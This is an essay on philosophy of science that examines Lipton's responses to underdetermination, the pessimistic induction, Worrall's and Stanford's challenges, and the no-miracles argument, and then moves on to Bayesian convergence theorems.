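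Lipton replies that false background beliefs can lead scientists to the wrong conclusion as well as leave them undecided. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago. He assumed that heat escaped from the interior only by conduction and that nothing inside produced more heat. These false assumptions led him to reject the very long ages that some geologists wanted, rather than leaving him undecided between a young Earth and an old one. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. So if scientists rank theories reliably, even if only coarsely, most of their background beliefs must be near the truth. In that case, ties between theories don't show that the theories scientists accept could be arbitrarily far from the truth.

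But those background theories won earlier rankings, and on the sceptic's view each of them had tied rivals too. Suppose each winner had nine unnoticed rivals that the evidence supported equally well, and only one of the ten was near the truth. If scientists had happened on one of the ten at random, about nine-tenths of their background theories would be badly wrong and their rankings would be unreliable. Scientists can therefore rank theories reliably only if either tied theories are usually so close to one another that it hardly matters which one scientists think of, or scientists have a knack for thinking of the right one. Lipton accepted that they have such a knack, but a sceptic may find it easier to believe that the rankings are unreliable.

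### Ranking everything at once

The sceptic can also try to remove the background by "going global", as Lipton called it. The sceptic then compares whole sets of beliefs, rather than asking how well the evidence supports one theory given everything else scientists believe, and claims that the best set always has an equal. Background beliefs cannot break this tie because they are already part of the sets being compared.

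A story by the mathematician Henri Poincaré shows what such a tie might look like. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, retells it. Flat creatures live on a flat disk that is hottest at the centre and cools to absolute zero at the edge. Everything on the disk shrinks as it cools, including the creatures and their measuring rods. Suppose that the disk has a radius of 100 metres and that a rod one metre long at the centre shrinks in proportion to the temperature, which falls with the square of the distance from the centre. Halfway out, the rod is only 75 centimetres long. A creature who lays it end to end from the centre to a point r metres away will count

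50 ln((100 + r)/(100 − r))

rod-lengths. That is 55 at 50 metres, 147 at 90 metres and 265 at 99 metres, and the count grows without limit near the edge, so she never gets there. The physicists on the disk assume that rods keep their length and conclude that they live on an infinite plane with a non-Euclidean geometry. Then one of them proposes that the world is a finite Euclidean disk on which cold shrinks everything. Light bends on its way across the disk in such a way that measurements with light rays can't settle the matter either.

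The evidence favours the infinite plane if we assume that rods keep their length, and the finite disk if we assume that they shrink. The two combinations of geometry and assumption fit the evidence equally well.

One of Lipton's two answers to the global sceptic was that scientists judge one theory at a time, against a background they are willing to revise, rather than ranking whole systems of belief. A sceptic who grants only that scientists can rank whole systems has not granted that their actual methods are reliable. Granting that would expose the sceptic to the objection from the background again.

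His other answer was that the global argument needs a common set of principles for ranking all the systems, and that no such principles are independent of the systems. A rule of induction that works in our world would fail in some others, and we learn from experience which rules work, so the rules amount to claims about the world. We also use ordinary scientific beliefs to judge what counts as evidence for what. On Poincaré's disk, "rods keep their length" is a belief about rods, but the physicists also use it to turn a count of rod-lengths into a distance. Two systems that differ on this belief therefore also differ on what the measurements show.

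These answers work against a sceptic who says that the evidence supports two systems equally by a standard that both accept. The sceptic could instead say that each system comes out best by its own rules. The physicists on the disk might then disagree for ever, with each camp taking every new measurement as confirmation. But this sceptic no longer grants that scientists rank anything reliably, and Lipton's argument needs that concession. This position also leaves the realist without a reason to prefer one system to the other, and Lipton admitted that he had no answer to wholesale doubt about induction.

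Acuña doubts that the global version matters to the philosophy of science. A complete "system of the world" would have to cover all phenomena, past, present and future, and nobody could know that a theory did so, because a new kind of phenomenon might always turn up and break the tie. He therefore compares the problem to Descartes' evil demon, which might be causing all our experiences. He is right that scientists will never be able to point to two such tied systems, but that doesn't show that there aren't any.

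### How fast is the solar system moving?

Lipton's reply has more trouble with a much smaller example. Newton held that bodies move through absolute space, which stays fixed whatever the bodies do, so the solar system has a velocity relative to space itself. In *To Save the Phenomena*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen considered a family of theories that each combine Newton's laws of motion and gravitation with the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity has a particular constant absolute velocity v. Newton believed that v = 0, but v could as well be 100 kilometres a second in any direction.

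All these theories make the same predictions. Take any history of the solar system that obeys Newton's laws, in which body i is at position xᵢ(t) at time t, and give every body the same extra velocity u:

xᵢ′(t) = xᵢ(t) + ut.

The distance between any two bodies is unchanged because the added ut cancels, and every acceleration is unchanged because u is constant. Gravitational forces depend only on the masses and distances, so they are also unchanged, and the new history still obeys Newton's laws of gravitation and motion. Astronomers would see the same eclipses at the same times in both histories and could not tell them apart by further observing the planets.

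The theories also share a background. An astronomer who believes that v is 0 and one who believes it is 100 kilometres a second use the same telescopes, clocks and laws of motion. However close to the truth these are, they give neither astronomer a reason to rank one velocity above the other. They also don't limit how wrong the astronomers could be about v. If the true velocity were 10,000 kilometres a second, both would be far off but would still rank theories about planets and comets as well as anyone. Lipton's argument assumed that false background beliefs distort rankings, but a false belief can't distort rankings that don't depend on it. So reliable ranking gives us reason to trust only the parts of the background that affect the rankings.

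Lipton could answer that he claimed only that scientists' theories are *mostly* near the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford points out that someone who picks the wrong velocity is still right about nearly everything else in Newton's theory. So the example doesn't refute Lipton's conclusion, but it shows how little his argument helps us choose between tied theories. IBE can't settle the choice either, because all the velocities explain the planets' motions equally well. The explanations share a set of laws, but none of them is the best.

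A realist can believe the shared laws and have no opinion about absolute velocity. Acuña goes further and argues that absolute velocity probably doesn't exist, because it plays no part in deriving anything observable. Newton believed in absolute space because acceleration has visible effects, such as water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket. But work between 1909 and the 1920s led to neo-Newtonian space-time, a structure that lets physicists describe acceleration without absolute velocity. Suppose a rocket starts at rest relative to a freely coasting probe, and ten seconds later is moving at 50 metres per second relative to it. Its average acceleration was 5 metres per second per second. We can calculate this without knowing the probe's absolute velocity, which isn't defined in neo-Newtonian space-time.

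This solution is satisfying, but it depends on the rivals having enough in common. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warn that there is no general guarantee of finding a version of two tied theories that keeps what they share and drops the rest. Ladyman and colleagues mention a much harder case, David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which makes exactly the same predictions as the elementary textbook theory. On the usual reading of the textbook theory, an electron generally has no definite position until somebody measures it, whereas in Bohm's theory it always has one and a wave guides its motion. A realist who believes only what the two theories share can believe in the wave and the statistics of the measurements, but can't say whether an unmeasured electron is in any particular place. That means giving up much more than an opinion about the solar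 system's absolute velocity.

### How common are ties?

Several philosophers doubt that such cases are common enough to threaten science as a whole. In the best-known paper expressing this doubt, *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991; reprinted in Balashov and Rosenberg 2002), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two theories make the same predictions only relative to the state of science at the time. New instruments change what people can observe. Theories also predict very little without other assumptions, which scientists revise and add to.

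For example, Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth, gave the same apparent positions for the planets as Copernicus's. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly in the sky over the year. Astronomers of Tycho's day couldn't see any shift, and Copernicans said the stars were too far away. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about a third of a second of arc in the star 61 Cygni. A follower of Tycho could still have accounted for this shift by making the stars swing along with the Sun, but this would have meant adding a strange new motion for which there was no other evidence.

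Evidence might have broken even the tie between absolute velocities. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an ether, a medium that fills space. If the ether had been at rest in absolute space, experiments with light could have revealed how fast the Earth was moving through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this motion and didn't find it. Newton's mechanics alone gives no way to measure absolute velocity, but together with a theory of light it could have given one.

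Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, notices a tension between the claim that no theories are empirically equivalent and the weaker claim that judgements of equivalence can turn out to be wrong. The argument about instruments and assumptions supports only the weaker claim. As the Stanford encyclopedia entry explains, a sceptic can therefore reply that underdetermination requires only that a theory have some equivalent rival at any given time, not always the same one.

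Laudan and Leplin also argue that theories with the same observable consequences may still differ in how well the evidence supports them. Some consequences of a theory are no evidence for it. For example, people who drink coffee for several days usually get over their colds, but this doesn't show that coffee cures colds, because they would have recovered anyway. Conversely, some evidence for a theory is not a consequence of it. Learning that a habitual drunkard cut the die for a coin may strengthen our suspicion that the coin is biased, although the hypothesis that it is biased entails nothing about who cut the die.

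One of two equivalent theories might gain support through a wider theory that entails it and not its rival. Laudan and Leplin illustrate this with continental drift, which implies both that the climate of each region has changed greatly and that the magnetism of old rocks no longer lines up with the Earth's magnetic pole as it once did. Measurements of the rocks support the theory of drift, and through it the claim about climate, although that claim implies nothing about magnetism. A rival claim with the same consequences for climate would not get this support if it didn't follow from drift.

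Laudan and Leplin rely here on the principle that whatever increases our confidence in a statement also increases our confidence in what the statement entails. This is not true in general. Suppose we learn that a card drawn from a full pack is red. The probability that it is the ace of hearts doubles from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace, which "the ace of hearts" entails, stays at 1/13. The principle works in the case of drift because a single process, the movement of the continents, would cause both the changes in climate and the changes in magnetism. If the theory had merely combined a claim about rocks with an unrelated claim about climate, evidence for one would not have supported the other. So the wider theory has to unify what it covers, and unification was one of Lipton's explanatory virtues.

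Background knowledge can also count against one of two equivalent theories. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalised Poincaré's story by showing that we can keep any geometry we like for the real world if we posit a "universal force" that distorts all measuring instruments alike. Acuña quotes Boyd's reply that known forces arise from matter and its motions, so everything we know about forces counts against one that doesn't. He also quotes the philosopher John Norton, who says universal forces are "exactly like the fairies at the bottom of my garden" because they always escape detection.

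This seems the right attitude for us to take, but physicists on Poincaré's disk who took it would be wrong, because the strange effect they dismissed as a fairy story is real there. Background knowledge reliably breaks ties between theories only if the unusual theory is false, and we can't tell from their shared predictions whether it is. It also can't determine the solar system's velocity, since what we know about forces favours no velocity over any other.

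Some philosophers have tried to show that *every* theory has an equivalent rival. André Kukla's recipe is to take any theory T and construct the claim that everything observable is just as T says but T is false. This rival makes the same predictions as T but doesn't explain them, so IBE would rank it below T, provided that explanatory power is a guide to truth. Stanford thinks such recipes only repeat the evil demon argument. On his view, they would cast doubt on any belief, even the belief that there is a table in the room, so they pose no special problem for scientific theories.

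The convincing examples nearly all come from highly mathematical physics, and most philosophers don't think they show that the rest of science has the same problem. Philip Kitcher's answer to a sceptic who thinks otherwise is "give us a rival explanation". John Earman is less confident. He mentions models of the universe that differ in overall shape, though even an observer who lived for ever could not tell them apart, and he worries that only lack of imagination stops us from seeing similar cases elsewhere. Kitcher's demand makes sense for working scientists, who can't test a theory against a rival that nobody has proposed. But it won't persuade a sceptic who accepts the no-privilege premise, because the sceptic's complaint is that scientists' failure to think of a rival is poor evidence that there isn't one. Stanford thinks the more serious threat comes from rivals that nobody has yet thought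 of and that the evidence available at the time supports equally well, whether or not later evidence could tell them apart.

### Does an empiricist need a true background?

Van Fraassen meant his example to favour constructive empiricism. If scientists need to believe only that Newton's theory is right about what can be observed, they needn't choose a velocity. But Lipton thought underconsideration threatened this view as much as it threatened realism. He also suspected, though he didn't argue for it, that scientists couldn't judge empirical adequacy reliably unless their background theories were true.

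Stathis Psillos made a similar charge in a 1996 paper, which Ladyman, van Fraassen and others answered the next year. Psillos argued that scientists' accepted theories greatly reduce the number of candidate hypotheses, which makes it reasonable to think that the truth is among them. He added that constructive empiricists must rely on background knowledge too, or they would have no reason to trust any prediction. So in his view the two sides disagree only about how much privilege scientists have. He admitted that realists take a greater risk by believing that their background theories are approximately true, but thought the risk worth taking to learn about unobservable causes.

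Ladyman and colleagues answered that an empiricist may need only an empirically adequate background, not a true one. They added that empiricists don't want what Psillos takes the extra risk to gain, and that the best-known arguments for believing the background to be true are inferences to the best explanation, the method in dispute. This last point doesn't apply to Lipton, who started from the sceptic's admission that scientists rank theories reliably. If he could have shown that judging adequacy requires a true background, he could have offered Psillos an argument that didn't assume IBE.

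The solar system's velocity suggests that the same reply doesn't always answer underdetermination. An astronomer who is wrong about the velocity can still judge whether a new theory of comets will predict their paths, but may misjudge a new theory of light. Imagine a world with an ether at rest in absolute space, through which the solar system moves at 300 kilometres a second. Astronomers who believe that the solar system is at rest will predict every eclipse correctly. But when somebody proposes the true theory of light, they will expect experiments to show only the effect of the Earth's motion around the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second. The experiments will show a much larger effect, and the astronomers may well blame the new theory. Their background beliefs were right about everything observable in mechanics, but a false belief about something unobservable misled them when they combined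 it with a new theory.

Lipton's suspicion has some merit, because empirically adequate theories can make false predictions when scientists combine them. An empiricist can correctly reply that background theories need to be adequate in combination with every theory scientists will test against them, and that this still falls short of truth. But this requirement is much stronger than "they save the phenomena" seemed to imply, and scientists can't check in advance that it holds for theories nobody has proposed.

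Ladyman and colleagues also replied, more radically, that Psillos had misunderstood van Fraassen's claim. Constructive empiricism is only a view about what science aims at, not about whether science achieves it or whether scientists are ever justified in thinking so. Van Fraassen rejects IBE as a rule for observable things as well as unobservable ones. He thinks that someone who hears scratching in the wall may rationally believe there is a mouse, but that no rule obliges them to. He compares this view of rationality to English law, which supposedly permits whatever it doesn't forbid, rather than Prussian law, which supposedly forbids whatever it doesn't permit. On this view, it is rational to believe anything that reason doesn't compel us to disbelieve, so a scientist may believe that a theory is true, or only that it is adequate, or neither.

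On this view, van Fraassen simply accepts the scepticism that Psillos held against him. Three of his paper's four authors were less comfortable, and thought that the worry might raise serious problems for constructive empiricism even about everyday objects. Psillos replied in a short rejoinder, but by then Lipton's argument no longer applied to van Fraassen's position. *Constructive empiricism*, a draft chapter, argues that an absolute scepticism about inductive inference lies behind van Fraassen's whole position. If so, he doesn't need scientists' background theories to be true, or even adequate, because he doesn't claim that scientists' judgements are reliable. But then he can't make Wray's claim that scientists *know* that their background theories save the phenomena.

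## Does the history of science show theories getting closer to the truth?

Lipton's arguments against the sceptic start from a premise the sceptic grants, that scientists are good at ranking theories. Many realists think they don't need this concession, because the history of science already shows theories improving. Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, lists this improvement among the four theses that define scientific realism. On his account, mature sciences progress largely by describing observable and unobservable things more and more accurately, and later theories build on the knowledge in earlier ones. Philosophers call this view convergent realism.

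The move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's is the standard example of theories getting closer to the truth. A body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv in Newton's mechanics and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) in Einstein's, where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two values differ by five parts in a billion. Newton's formula is a limiting case of Einstein's, which means that the new theory gives almost exactly the old result under certain conditions, here low speeds. If every change of theory were like this one, the history of science would look like a series of increasingly accurate theories.

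Convergent realists usually add that their view explains why science works. If theories are nearly true and getting nearer, we should expect them to predict well, so convergent realists count successful predictions as evidence for their view.

### Successful theories of things that don't exist

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked almost every step of this reasoning. Philosophers say that a term refers if it names something that exists, as "electron" does and "phlogiston" doesn't. Laudan assumed that no realist would call a theory approximately true if its central terms didn't refer. He then listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but had central terms that didn't refer. They included theories of the crystalline spheres supposed to carry the planets in ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric, the vital forces of physiology,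 and the ether. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, there were half a dozen successful ones whose terms don't.

The ether is his best example. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in an elastic medium, the ether, that fills all of space. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, as bright as if the disc weren't there. Most of Fresnel's contemporaries thought this consequence refuted his theory. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Physicists no longer believe in Fresnel's ether, but James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than anything else physicists had postulated. Atomic theories, which we now think were about something real, were much less successful at the time.

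Laudan also denied that later theories usually preserve earlier ones. Newton's formula for momentum survives as a limiting case of Einstein's, but nineteenth-century laws about the ether's density and its interaction with matter could not be limiting cases of a theory that has no ether. This loss matters to realists because they thought the old theory was right about what exists as well as about the numbers.

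Some realists reply that their claim covers only mature sciences. This excludes the theory of humours, but not nineteenth-century optics, which was about as mature as any science of its time. Laudan added that if a science counts as mature only once each theory preserves the one before it, the realists' claim is true by definition.

He thought that realists had failed to explain the success of science and that a theory's success did not guarantee that it was nearly true, but he said he had not refuted realism in principle.

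### The pessimistic induction

Other philosophers draw a bolder conclusion from the same history, known as the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes it as the claim that current theories will sooner or later be abandoned, as successful theories were in the past. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, called it the disaster argument and reduced it to the simple generalisation that because all past theories have been false, all present and future ones will be false too.

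Lipton thought most realists gave in far too easily to the argument from the failures of past theories. Some retreat to the claim that theories are only approximately true. This concedes that all theories will turn out to be false and, in his opinion, underestimates how badly wrong many old ones were. Others believe only the parts of a theory that have survived earlier changes.

His own first complaint was that the argument works like judo, using an opponent's strength against them. We think the phlogiston theory is false because we accept modern chemistry, in which burning things combine with oxygen. The pessimist then uses the falsity of the phlogiston theory as a reason to doubt modern chemistry. So an experiment that refuted the phlogiston theory and supported the oxygen theory would also count, indirectly, against the oxygen theory.

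This is odd, but it doesn't defeat the pessimist's argument, which doesn't require believing modern chemistry. If modern chemistry is true, chemists of the past were badly wrong for a long time, and if it is false, chemists are badly wrong now. Either way, successful chemists have believed false theories, and the pessimist can ask why anyone should trust the latest one.

### Would the evidence have been different?

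Lipton's main objection uses a general test for inductive arguments that he adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In a good inductive inference, the evidence tracks the conclusion, meaning that if the conclusion had been false, we would not have had the evidence and would not have drawn the conclusion. Doctors can infer measles from Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, because a patient without measles would not have them. But Lipton could not safely infer from a hot dinner that he had put it in the oven, because if he hadn't, his wife would have.

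Pessimists infer that present theories are false from the fact that past theories were false. But past theories would have been false even if present theories were true, because the two contradict each other. This fact therefore seems to be no evidence that present theories are false.

Lipton saw that this was too quick. If someone who has often lied to you takes back her last story and tells you a new one, the old story would have been false even if the new one were true. Her record is still an excellent reason to distrust her, because it shows that she is dishonest, and an honest person would have told you different things. The pessimist should therefore argue first that the record shows scientists are not very good at finding true theories, and second that people who are not very good at it will go on failing. This version might pass the test, since competent scientists would surely have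 got something right by now.

### A run of false theories

To block this version, Lipton turned to the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as a cycle of conjecture and refutation in which scientists propose a bold theory, try to refute it, and replace it with an incompatible one when they succeed. Scientists who work this way will discard many theories even if they are very good at their job and will one day reach the truth, so the discarded theories don't show that they are incompetent. Lipton called this reply Darwinian, because theories compete and the failures die out. The reply doesn't excuse the liar, since we have no reason to think she is working towards the truth by trial and error.

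How much the reply achieves depends on how many theories scientists have discarded and on how likely the optimist thinks each new theory is to be true. Suppose that scientists have discarded nine theories and now accept a tenth. An optimist thinks each new theory has a 10% chance of being true, and that scientists never discard a true one. A pessimist thinks the chance is zero. The probability of nine failures in a row is then 1 for the pessimist and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, for the optimist. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the optimist's view a probability of about 0.28, which is lower but still a serious possibility. If the optimist had put the chance of truth at 50%, however, the probability of nine failures would have been 0.002, and the record would have nearly refuted the view.

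Lipton was therefore right that a run of false theories doesn't show that science will never reach the truth, but a long run is some evidence against the view that it gets there quickly. His reply also gives little reason to believe the theory scientists hold now. Even if the optimist who settled for 10% is right, the tenth theory began with only a one in ten chance of being true.

Lipton had another reply, which gives more support to present theories. Anyone who has seen only British ravens should hesitate to conclude that Arctic ravens are black, because the Arctic differs in ways that might affect a bird's colour. Present science likewise differs from past science in ways that affect whether its theories are true. Scientists now have far more data and better instruments, and they know where earlier theories went wrong. In his 2004 Royal Society lecture, published in 2005, Lipton suggested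 that we may have more reason to believe a theory whose predecessors failed than if it had been the first in its field, because the failures teach scientists what to avoid.

But scientists in any period could have said this. A physicist in 1890 had much better instruments than Newton's contemporaries and knew why Newton's theory of light had failed, and would still have said that space was full of ether. Lipton answered that the twentieth century had produced so much science, compared with everything before it, that the failures so far may belong to an early stage. He admitted that this leaves open the central question of whether scientists would have reached the truth by now if they were ever going to. Also, if most of science lies ahead, most of the corrections may lie ahead as well.

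Borrowing from Popper also has a drawback. Popper held that positive evidence never supports a theory. Seeing a thousand white swans gives no support to the claim that all swans are white, whereas one black swan refutes it. He still considered himself a realist, because a scientist who wants the truth can reasonably prefer a theory that may be true to one that is known to be false. Lipton objected that a failed prediction seldom refutes a theory so cleanly, since the instruments or some other assumption may be at fault. He also thought Popper gave up far too much, because on Popper's view nobody ever has a reason to think any scientific claim is even roughly correct.

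Lipton wanted the cycle of conjecture and refutation without the scepticism, so he insisted that eliminating a theory's rivals can give scientists a reason to believe it. But he suspected that he would have to compromise and accept that a high-level theory's success at prediction may not show that it is true, even though science as a whole tends towards the truth in the long run. That would bring him back to the modest claim that each theory is likelier to be true than the last, which in 1993 he had thought conceded too much.

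### Worrall's answer

John Worrall replied to Lipton's paper the same year. He argued that even Lipton's endorsements of the strongest arguments from science's track record are very weak, and he blamed this on reliabilism, the view that knowledge depends on whether a method in fact leads reliably to the truth.

Lipton held that physicists can infer the behaviour of electrons from the trails in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks, so long as the trail would not have been there without the electron. Van Fraassen could accept this and remain agnostic about electrons. Lipton's condition describes a good inference, but we can't tell whether an inference meets it unless we already know what would have happened if the theory had been false. A reliabilist will fairly reply that people can know things without being able to show that they know them. But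 that reply doesn't establish whether science's methods are reliable, which is what we were examining its track record to find out.

Worrall's *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism* suggests treating the history of science as a challenge to realists rather than as the premise of an induction. Fresnel's theory made spectacular predictions and turned out to be false, so how can a realist be confident about theories that make such predictions today? Lipton's tracking test doesn't apply to this challenge, which involves no inference from the falsity of past theories to the falsity of present ones. The challenge is also closer to what Laudan argued.

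Worrall thinks realists can answer the argument from abandoned past theories, because scientists have not abandoned all of them. They still hold that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and that light has a finite speed. Upheavals mostly affect the most fundamental theories, and even among these, general relativity survived the quantum revolution.

Worrall also sets a higher standard for success by requiring a theory to predict a kind of result that scientists did not use in constructing it. Ptolemy's followers could derive the backward loops that planets seem to make in the sky, but only because they had chosen the sizes and speeds of his circles to produce those loops, so the derivation should not count as a success. Worrall argues that only one of Laudan's twelve examples, the wave theory of light, meets this standard. He notes that Stathis Psillos would add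 caloric.

Even one example causes difficulty, since Worrall accepts that a few radically false theories with striking predictions would ruin the realist's case. He responds with structural realism, the view that successful theories are right about how things are related, even if they are wrong about what the things are. Fresnel was wrong about the medium that carries light, but his equations for how much light a sheet of glass reflects got the relations right, since they also follow from Maxwell's later theory, in which light is an electromagnetic wave.

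Lipton disliked this kind of retreat. He argued that scientists' present theories often seem strongest where they break with their predecessors, so it is perverse to believe only the parts that stayed the same. Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight supports his point, since it is one of the best-known successes of general relativity and it departs from Newton. But a structural realist could believe Einstein's equations because of that success, without waiting to see whether they survive the next scientific revolution. It is harder to say whether someone who believes only the equations believes enough to be a realist.

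### Theories nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford, who regards rivals that nobody has yet thought of as the most serious kind of underdetermination, draws a different lesson from history. He looks at scientists' ability to think of alternatives rather than at how their theories turned out. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they knew of, when another theory, which nobody had thought of yet, was about equally well supported by the evidence. Later scientists thought of that theory and accepted it. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

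One of Stanford's cases is the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin proposed in 1868, in which every part of the body throws off tiny particles that collect in the eggs and sperm and pass on the parent's features. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent's body did not produce. That idea would have fitted the facts Darwin was trying to explain just as well.

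The Darwinian reply doesn't answer this argument. Sometimes scientists knew about a discarded theory's eventual successor and had good reasons to reject it, as geologists did with continental drift. In other cases, nobody had thought of the successor. Conjecture and refutation would produce plenty of discarded theories either way, so the discarded theories alone are little evidence of how good scientists are at thinking of alternatives. But Stanford's evidence is specifically that nobody had thought of the successors. That would have happened much less often if scientists were good at thinking of all the serious rivals, so his evidence passes Lipton's own test.

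Lipton's point that science has changed is only partly relevant to the argument. More data can rule out rival theories before anyone thinks of them, scientists who know how earlier theories failed have more hints about what to try next, and there are far more scientists. But better instruments don't make anyone better at inventing theories, and the hardest new ideas may be the ones that require giving up an assumption everybody shares.

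Lipton came closest to an answer in his 1993 paper, where he concluded that reliable rankers must regularly think of theories that are near the truth. Stanford could accept this reasoning and take the record of missed alternatives as evidence that scientists don't think of the truth often enough to be reliable rankers. Lipton could reply that even when scientists missed a rival, the theory they accepted may have been close to the truth. That reply works quite well for Newton's theory of gravity, but it is much less convincing for Darwin's hereditary particles.

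### Would success be a miracle?

Realists also argue from the history of science. In the miracle argument, they infer that a theory is true from the success of its predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made the argument famous, called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Lipton compared the reasoning to checking a map of a rainforest. You can't check all of it, but wherever you do check, the map is right. It might be wrong everywhere else, but that would be an extraordinary coincidence, so you conclude that the map is accurate in general.

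The no-miracles argument is itself an inference to the best explanation (IBE), since it recommends realism as the best explanation of the success of science. Critics therefore object that it uses IBE to defend IBE. Laudan argued that anti-realists, who deny that a scientific theory must be true because its consequences are true, will hardly accept a philosophical theory on the same grounds. He added that realists demand new predictions from a scientific theory before they believe it, but have never used realism itself to make any.

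Lipton didn't think circularity was the miracle argument's main fault. He compared the argument to justifying induction by its past success, which Hume dismissed as circular. That justification won't persuade someone who refuses to use induction, but people who already use it can learn something from its success, because they have checked many of their past predictions and could have found them wrong. He contrasted this with self-certification, in which people trust an instrument because its past readings were correct, but their only evidence that the readings were correct is the instrument itself. They learn nothing from this, because they would have reached the same conclusion with a broken instrument.

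By this standard the miracle argument could help people who already reason by IBE, but Lipton argued that it still fails them because it adds no evidence. Physicists had already counted the bright spot in Fresnel's favour, so a philosopher who says that the spot would be a miracle if Fresnel's theory were false is counting it again. The argument also considers only the theory's success and ignores what the theory says. On that basis, any rival that made the same predictions would explain the success equally well.

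Van Fraassen explained the success of science without appealing to truth. Scientists throw out theories that fail, so the ones they keep are successful. Lipton replied that this explains why all accepted theories are successful, but not why any particular one is. If a club admits only people with red hair, the rule explains why every member has red hair, but not why Tim, one of the members, does. His genes explain that. So van Fraassen's explanation and the realist's could both be true.

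### The rare disease

The objection that most troubled Lipton in the lecture, which he credited to Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000), concerns probability. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test always detects the disease, but also comes out positive for 5% of the people who don't have it. A patient tests positive. How likely is she to be ill?

When researchers put this question to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, the commonest answer was 95%. But if 1,000 people take the test, the one who is ill will test positive, and so will about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. The probability that the patient is ill is therefore

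1 / (1 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 0.0196,

or just under 2%. The positive result has made the disease almost 20 times as likely as before, but it was so rare to begin with that the patient is probably healthy.

In science, theories correspond to the people, truth to illness, and a long run of precise and successful predictions to a positive test. A true theory always passes, provided that the instruments and the other assumptions are sound, and a false one hardly ever does. In the miracle argument, realists conclude from the rarity of success among false theories that a successful theory is probably true. But even if most false theories are unsuccessful, most successful theories may still be false. If only one theory in 1,000 is true and 5% of the false ones are successful, a successful theory has about a 2% chance of being true, the same as the patient's chance of being ill.

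More generally, if a proportion p of theories are true and a proportion f of the false ones are successful, the probability that a successful theory is true is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If every true theory is successful and 5% of false ones are too, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false only if more than one theory in 21 is true to begin with. Lipton thought the proportion of true theories must be tiny, because underdetermination guarantees that countless false theories would have been just as successful as the true one.

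Worrall objects that theories don't come from a population with a known proportion of true ones. A patient comes from a town where a certain proportion of people are ill, but Fresnel's theory wasn't drawn from an urn containing every possible theory of light, and nobody knows what proportion of the theories in such an urn would be true. He adds that even in the disease example, the doctors may not have been as foolish as they look, because people usually go to a clinic for a reason. If one in ten of the patients tested is ill, the probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 69% rather than 2%.

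This is a good objection to using any particular number, but it doesn't rescue the miracle argument, because we can't say how probable a theory is after its success without some idea of how plausible it was before. Worrall largely accepts this. He thinks the miracle argument rests on an intuition that nobody can turn into a proof, and that the intuition makes realism a reasonable default until somebody defeats it. Boyd, a realist, points out that even if the argument gives us a reason to think realism is true, it doesn't show where the empiricist went wrong in holding that evidence can never favour one of two theories that make the same predictions.

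### Lipton's verdict

Lipton concluded in the lecture that the pessimistic induction does not undermine realism and the miracle argument does not support it. He knew of no other argument that came close to settling the question. He didn't think scientists should therefore become agnostics, or that they could. A philosopher may prove to an audience that they have no more reason to leave by the door than by the window, and the audience will still leave by the door. Scientists can't help believing many of their theories, and if their methods are in fact reliable, they know a great deal about the world whether or not anyone can show that they do.

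The tone of the 1993 paper was very different. In it, Lipton said that scientists must have a knack for thinking of the truth, which he found far more plausible than the ignorance his opponents would have to accept. That conclusion would also have helped with the problem of the rare disease. True theories may be a tiny minority of all possible theories, but scientists test only the ones they think of. If they have the knack, and one in five of the theories they test is true, a successful theory has an 83% chance of being true.

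Lipton didn't use the argument this way in the lecture, and he couldn't have without assuming what was in dispute. The sceptic he argued against in 1993 had granted that scientists rank theories reliably. In the lecture he was asking whether science finds the truth at all, so he couldn't rely on that concession.

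## When does probability theory guarantee that explanatory reasoning finds the truth?

The rare-disease calculation in Lipton's lecture was an application of Bayes' rule, which tells people how far to revise their confidence in a hypothesis H when they learn some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The prior probability, P(H), is how probable H was before the evidence came in. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior probability. Lipton's "likeliness" is closer to the posterior probability than to the likelihood. Bayesians hold that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change by this rule.

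Bayes's rule doesn't mention explanation, but mathematicians have proved theorems about when people who follow it will reach the truth. Lipton's account has no comparable theorems, so a defender of inference to the best explanation would like to use these.

### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose someone has several hypotheses and keeps collecting evidence of a kind that would eventually tell them apart. The convergence theorems, which go back to Joseph Doob's work in the 1940s, imply that if the true hypothesis began with any probability above zero, its probability will almost certainly approach 1. If the hypotheses form a continuous range, such as every possible chance that a coin lands heads, and each has probability zero, then probability will almost certainly concentrate around the true value as long as every interval around it, however narrow, began with a probability above zero.

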